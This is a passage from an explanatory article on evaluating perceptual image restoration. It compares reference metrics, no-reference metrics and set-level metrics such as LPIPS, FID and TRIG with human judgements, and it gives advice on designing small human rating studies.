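Small quality differences are hard for every metric. *Fine-Grained Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (Sheng, Pan et al., 2026) divided PIPAL's images into five bands by human score. LPIPS had an SRCC of 0.612 on the whole dataset but averaged 0.16 within the bands, ranging from −0.034 to 0.325.

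Sheng and colleagues take such drops as evidence that current metrics are inadequate for fine comparisons. But the formula from the section on generative models, $r=s/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, predicts a drop of about this size from random error alone. An overall correlation of 0.612 implies an error $e$ about 1.29 times the spread of quality $s$. If the scores are evenly distributed, each band has a fifth of the spread, and the expected correlation is

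$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2+1.29^2}}\approx 0.15$$

So LPIPS doesn't need a special defect with close comparisons to fail at them. Its ordinary error is simply larger than the differences.

The gaps between metrics also become smaller. Sheng and colleagues collected 30,886 pairs of restored images with small but visible differences, covering tasks such as deblurring, denoising and super-resolution. The pairs come from existing datasets, most of which predate diffusion models. After retraining on these pairs, LPIPS matched human judgements on 71.1% of pairs, DISTS on 72.1% and A-FINE on 73.6%. SSIM, which has no learned parameters, reached 70.2%.

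### Scoring an image without a reference

No-reference metrics don't compare an image with an original, so a flawed original can't distort their scores. Several did better than LPIPS on newer models. On DRealSR, where LPIPS had a slightly negative correlation with human judgements, DeQA-Score reached a correlation of 0.437. Yu and colleagues found that average scores on three other no-reference metrics (MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA) rose from regression models to GANs to diffusion models, which matches the order people tend to prefer.

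But it is easy to raise the scores of no-reference metrics without improving the picture. Yu and colleagues show that unsharp masking, a standard filter that strengthens edges and fine texture, can do this, as can skipping the smoothing step when shrinking an image. In their examples, over-sharpened pictures with cluttered texture scored higher than pictures that look more natural. They don't measure how often this happens, but a developer who tunes a model to such a metric has an incentive to use these methods.

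The same metrics can penalize deliberate blur, such as the soft background of a portrait or the streaks behind a moving car. Yu and colleagues show cases where a restored image with a sharpened background scored higher than the original.

The other limitation of no-reference metrics is that they have no information about what the image should contain. The shop sign with well-formed letters and the wrong name would get a top score. Su and colleagues report a case in which CLIP-IQA gave the higher score to an enlargement with altered characters. No-reference metrics are therefore unsuitable as the only evidence where accuracy matters. A-FINE does use a reference, but its correlation with human ratings was only 0.173 in the study of hallucinated content.

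Some no-reference metrics don't work even for appearance. NIQE, which compares an image with statistics of natural photographs, had an SRCC of −0.077 on DISRQAD's diffusion outputs.

### Comparing whole sets of images

Without an original to compare with, researchers usually report FID, the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones. It summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features:

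$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu-\mu'\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, FID is $(\mu-\mu')^2+(\sigma-\sigma')^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A model that repeatedly produced one flawless photograph would have no variation, so its FID would be poor. FID therefore measures both variety and realism, and it can't score a single image.

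In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) tested it against the question of whether an image is real, which most studies of LPIPS leave out. They showed 20 people 720 photographs of faces and 720 faces made by a GAN, each for about a third of a second. The generated faces came from 24 stages in the training of one model, over which FID fell from 20.8 to 4.7.

FID followed the judgements well overall. With each additional point of FID, the odds that people called a face real fell by about 27%. People called the best generated faces real more often than the photographs. This was a fairly easy test for FID, since all the generated images came from one model that was steadily improving.

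Individual faces often departed from the trend. Badly drawn glasses or odd skin texture made people reject faces from stages with a good FID, and well-drawn glasses made them more likely to accept faces from worse stages. Nierula and colleagues call these blind spots of FID. That criticism is partly unfair, because all 30 faces from one stage share one FID value, which can't reflect differences between them.

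TRIG is a newer set-level metric for texture. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRIG* that a network trained to name objects learns to ignore the small variations that make up texture. So they start from the discriminator of a GAN trained on photographs of textures. The discriminator is the part that learns to tell real images from generated ones. They keep its early layers fixed and train a small additional network on real photographs with some regions spoiled by blur, noise or altered frequencies.

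The damage is chosen to separate unrealistic texture from ordinary softness. A blurred background is natural, but uniform blur on just one object, whatever its distance from the camera, is not. To compare two sets of images, TRIG averages the features over each image and projects the averages onto many random directions. It then sorts the values along each direction and measures how far apart the two sorted lists are.

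Xu and colleagues compared set-level metrics with two sets of human judgements. The first was RAISE, an existing collection of realness ratings, which they divided into 24 groups by score. For the second, 24 people compared images from several sources and chose the one with more realistic texture, making 4,800 choices in total. A good metric should give smaller distances to more realistic images, so its rank correlation (SRCC) with human judgements should be close to −1. Gram-MMD is another texture metric, and CMMD compares CLIP features.

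| Metric | RAISE | Texture choices |
|---|---|---|
| FID | +0.269 | +0.467 |
| KID | −0.093 | −0.100 |
| CMMD | +0.044 | −0.683 |
| Gram-MMD (better of two versions) | −0.743 | −0.600 |
| TRIG | −0.747 | −0.750 |

FID moved in the wrong direction in both tests. This is consistent with the result on faces, because these tests compared images from different sources rather than stages of one model. The tests may also have put FID at a disadvantage, because each used only 1,000 real images as the reference set, too few to estimate reliably how FID's 2,048 features vary together.

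TRIG's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. It is almost level with Gram-MMD on RAISE, and its uncertainty range overlaps almost completely with CMMD's in the test with texture choices. The result also depends on training details. When Xu and colleagues left out the added noise, the correlation with texture choices changed from −0.750 to +0.300. Still, TRIG and Gram-MMD are among the few automatic measures here that researchers have compared with human ratings of realism rather than similarity or quality.

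### The argument for putting human judgement first

Yu and colleagues argue in a position paper that reviewers expect better metric scores, so researchers tune their models to produce them, even when the scores no longer match what people see. They reviewed 26 image-restoration models published from 2014 to 2025 and found that about 96% of the papers reported PSNR, while only 19% included a user study.

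They also object to single overall scores, including those from human raters. In their user study, people preferred SUPIR, a diffusion model, to HAT, a non-diffusion model, in 83.5% of cases overall, but they preferred HAT in 77.7% of cases for hand-drawn pictures and 66.6% for cartoons. An average would hide SUPIR's tendency to distort drawings.

They therefore propose that reviewers should not reject a generative method over a small drop in PSNR, and that benchmarks should report results separately for each kind of scene. They also propose that researchers make human-aligned evaluation their main evidence, and that the field build a public site where people compare anonymous pairs of outputs.

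Yu and colleagues see considerable merit in three objections to relying on human raters: human studies are expensive and slow, people disagree with one another and with themselves, and metrics give the same answer every time, which lets researchers compare work across years. They still argue that researchers should use metrics for training, quick checks and large comparisons, but not to decide whether a generative method is better. They also accept that accuracy comes first in fields such as medical imaging and remote sensing.

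Human ratings are practical for a final comparison, but not for the hundreds of checks that developers make while training a model. SRIQA-Bench needed 55,000 judgements, which would take about 52 hours at 3.4 seconds each, the average on DiffIQA. That is 1.3 hours for each of the 40 raters.

Raters disagree, but the average of enough answers can still be informative. In the study of faces, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.301, yet the averages over 20 people fell clearly as FID rose.

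Reproducibility is the hardest of the three, and the proposed public site alone would not solve it. Its raters and images would change over time, so scores from different years might not be comparable. Nierula and colleagues add that people get better at spotting generated images with practice, which could shift the results even with the same raters. Publishing a fixed set of images and every individual rating would help.

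### Running a small rating study

The design of a rating study should depend on the claim it has to support. If the claim is that a model reproduces the original, raters need to see the original and choose the closer of two results. If the claim is that the images look good, raters can compare results without the original. If the claim is that the images look real, raters need to see them mixed with real photographs and say which are which, as in the study of faces.

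The best format for human ratings depends on how many images there are and how similar they are. Untrained people find it easier to choose between two images than to rate one, and pairwise choices are more reliable when the differences are small. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of images, and scores from pairs can't be compared between photographs. Rating images one at a time scales better, which is why Kukuzei and colleagues did this for 14,000 outputs. They trained the raters first and mixed in images with known answers to screen out careless raters.

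They chose 13 ratings per image based on the pilot with 50 outputs. Averages of 13 ratings had an SRCC of 0.983 with averages of 20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.970 to 0.990. Ten ratings gave the same 0.983 and twelve gave 0.974, so the pilot was too small to identify a best number. The 13 ratings were probably also among the 20, which would inflate the correlation. If so, and if raters' errors are random and independent, two separate panels of 13 would correlate at roughly 0.90.

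A panel of 13 raters is good enough to rank images of clearly different quality, but close comparisons need more. If 60% of people prefer one image, the majority of a 13-person panel will pick the other about 23% of the time. Distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split takes about 100 independent choices. A study comparing two models rather than two images can collect those choices across many photographs.

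Researchers can use the ratings to check whether a metric is usable for the remaining images. They should calculate the SRCC within each photograph and separately for each model, because pooled figures can hide failures such as Q-Align's on DiT4SR. Splitting the raters into two halves and correlating their average ratings shows how much agreement any metric could reach. The ratings used for this check must not have been used to choose or tune the metric. If the metric comes close to the agreement between the two halves, it can replace raters on further images of the same kind from the same models, but a new kind of model requires new ratings.
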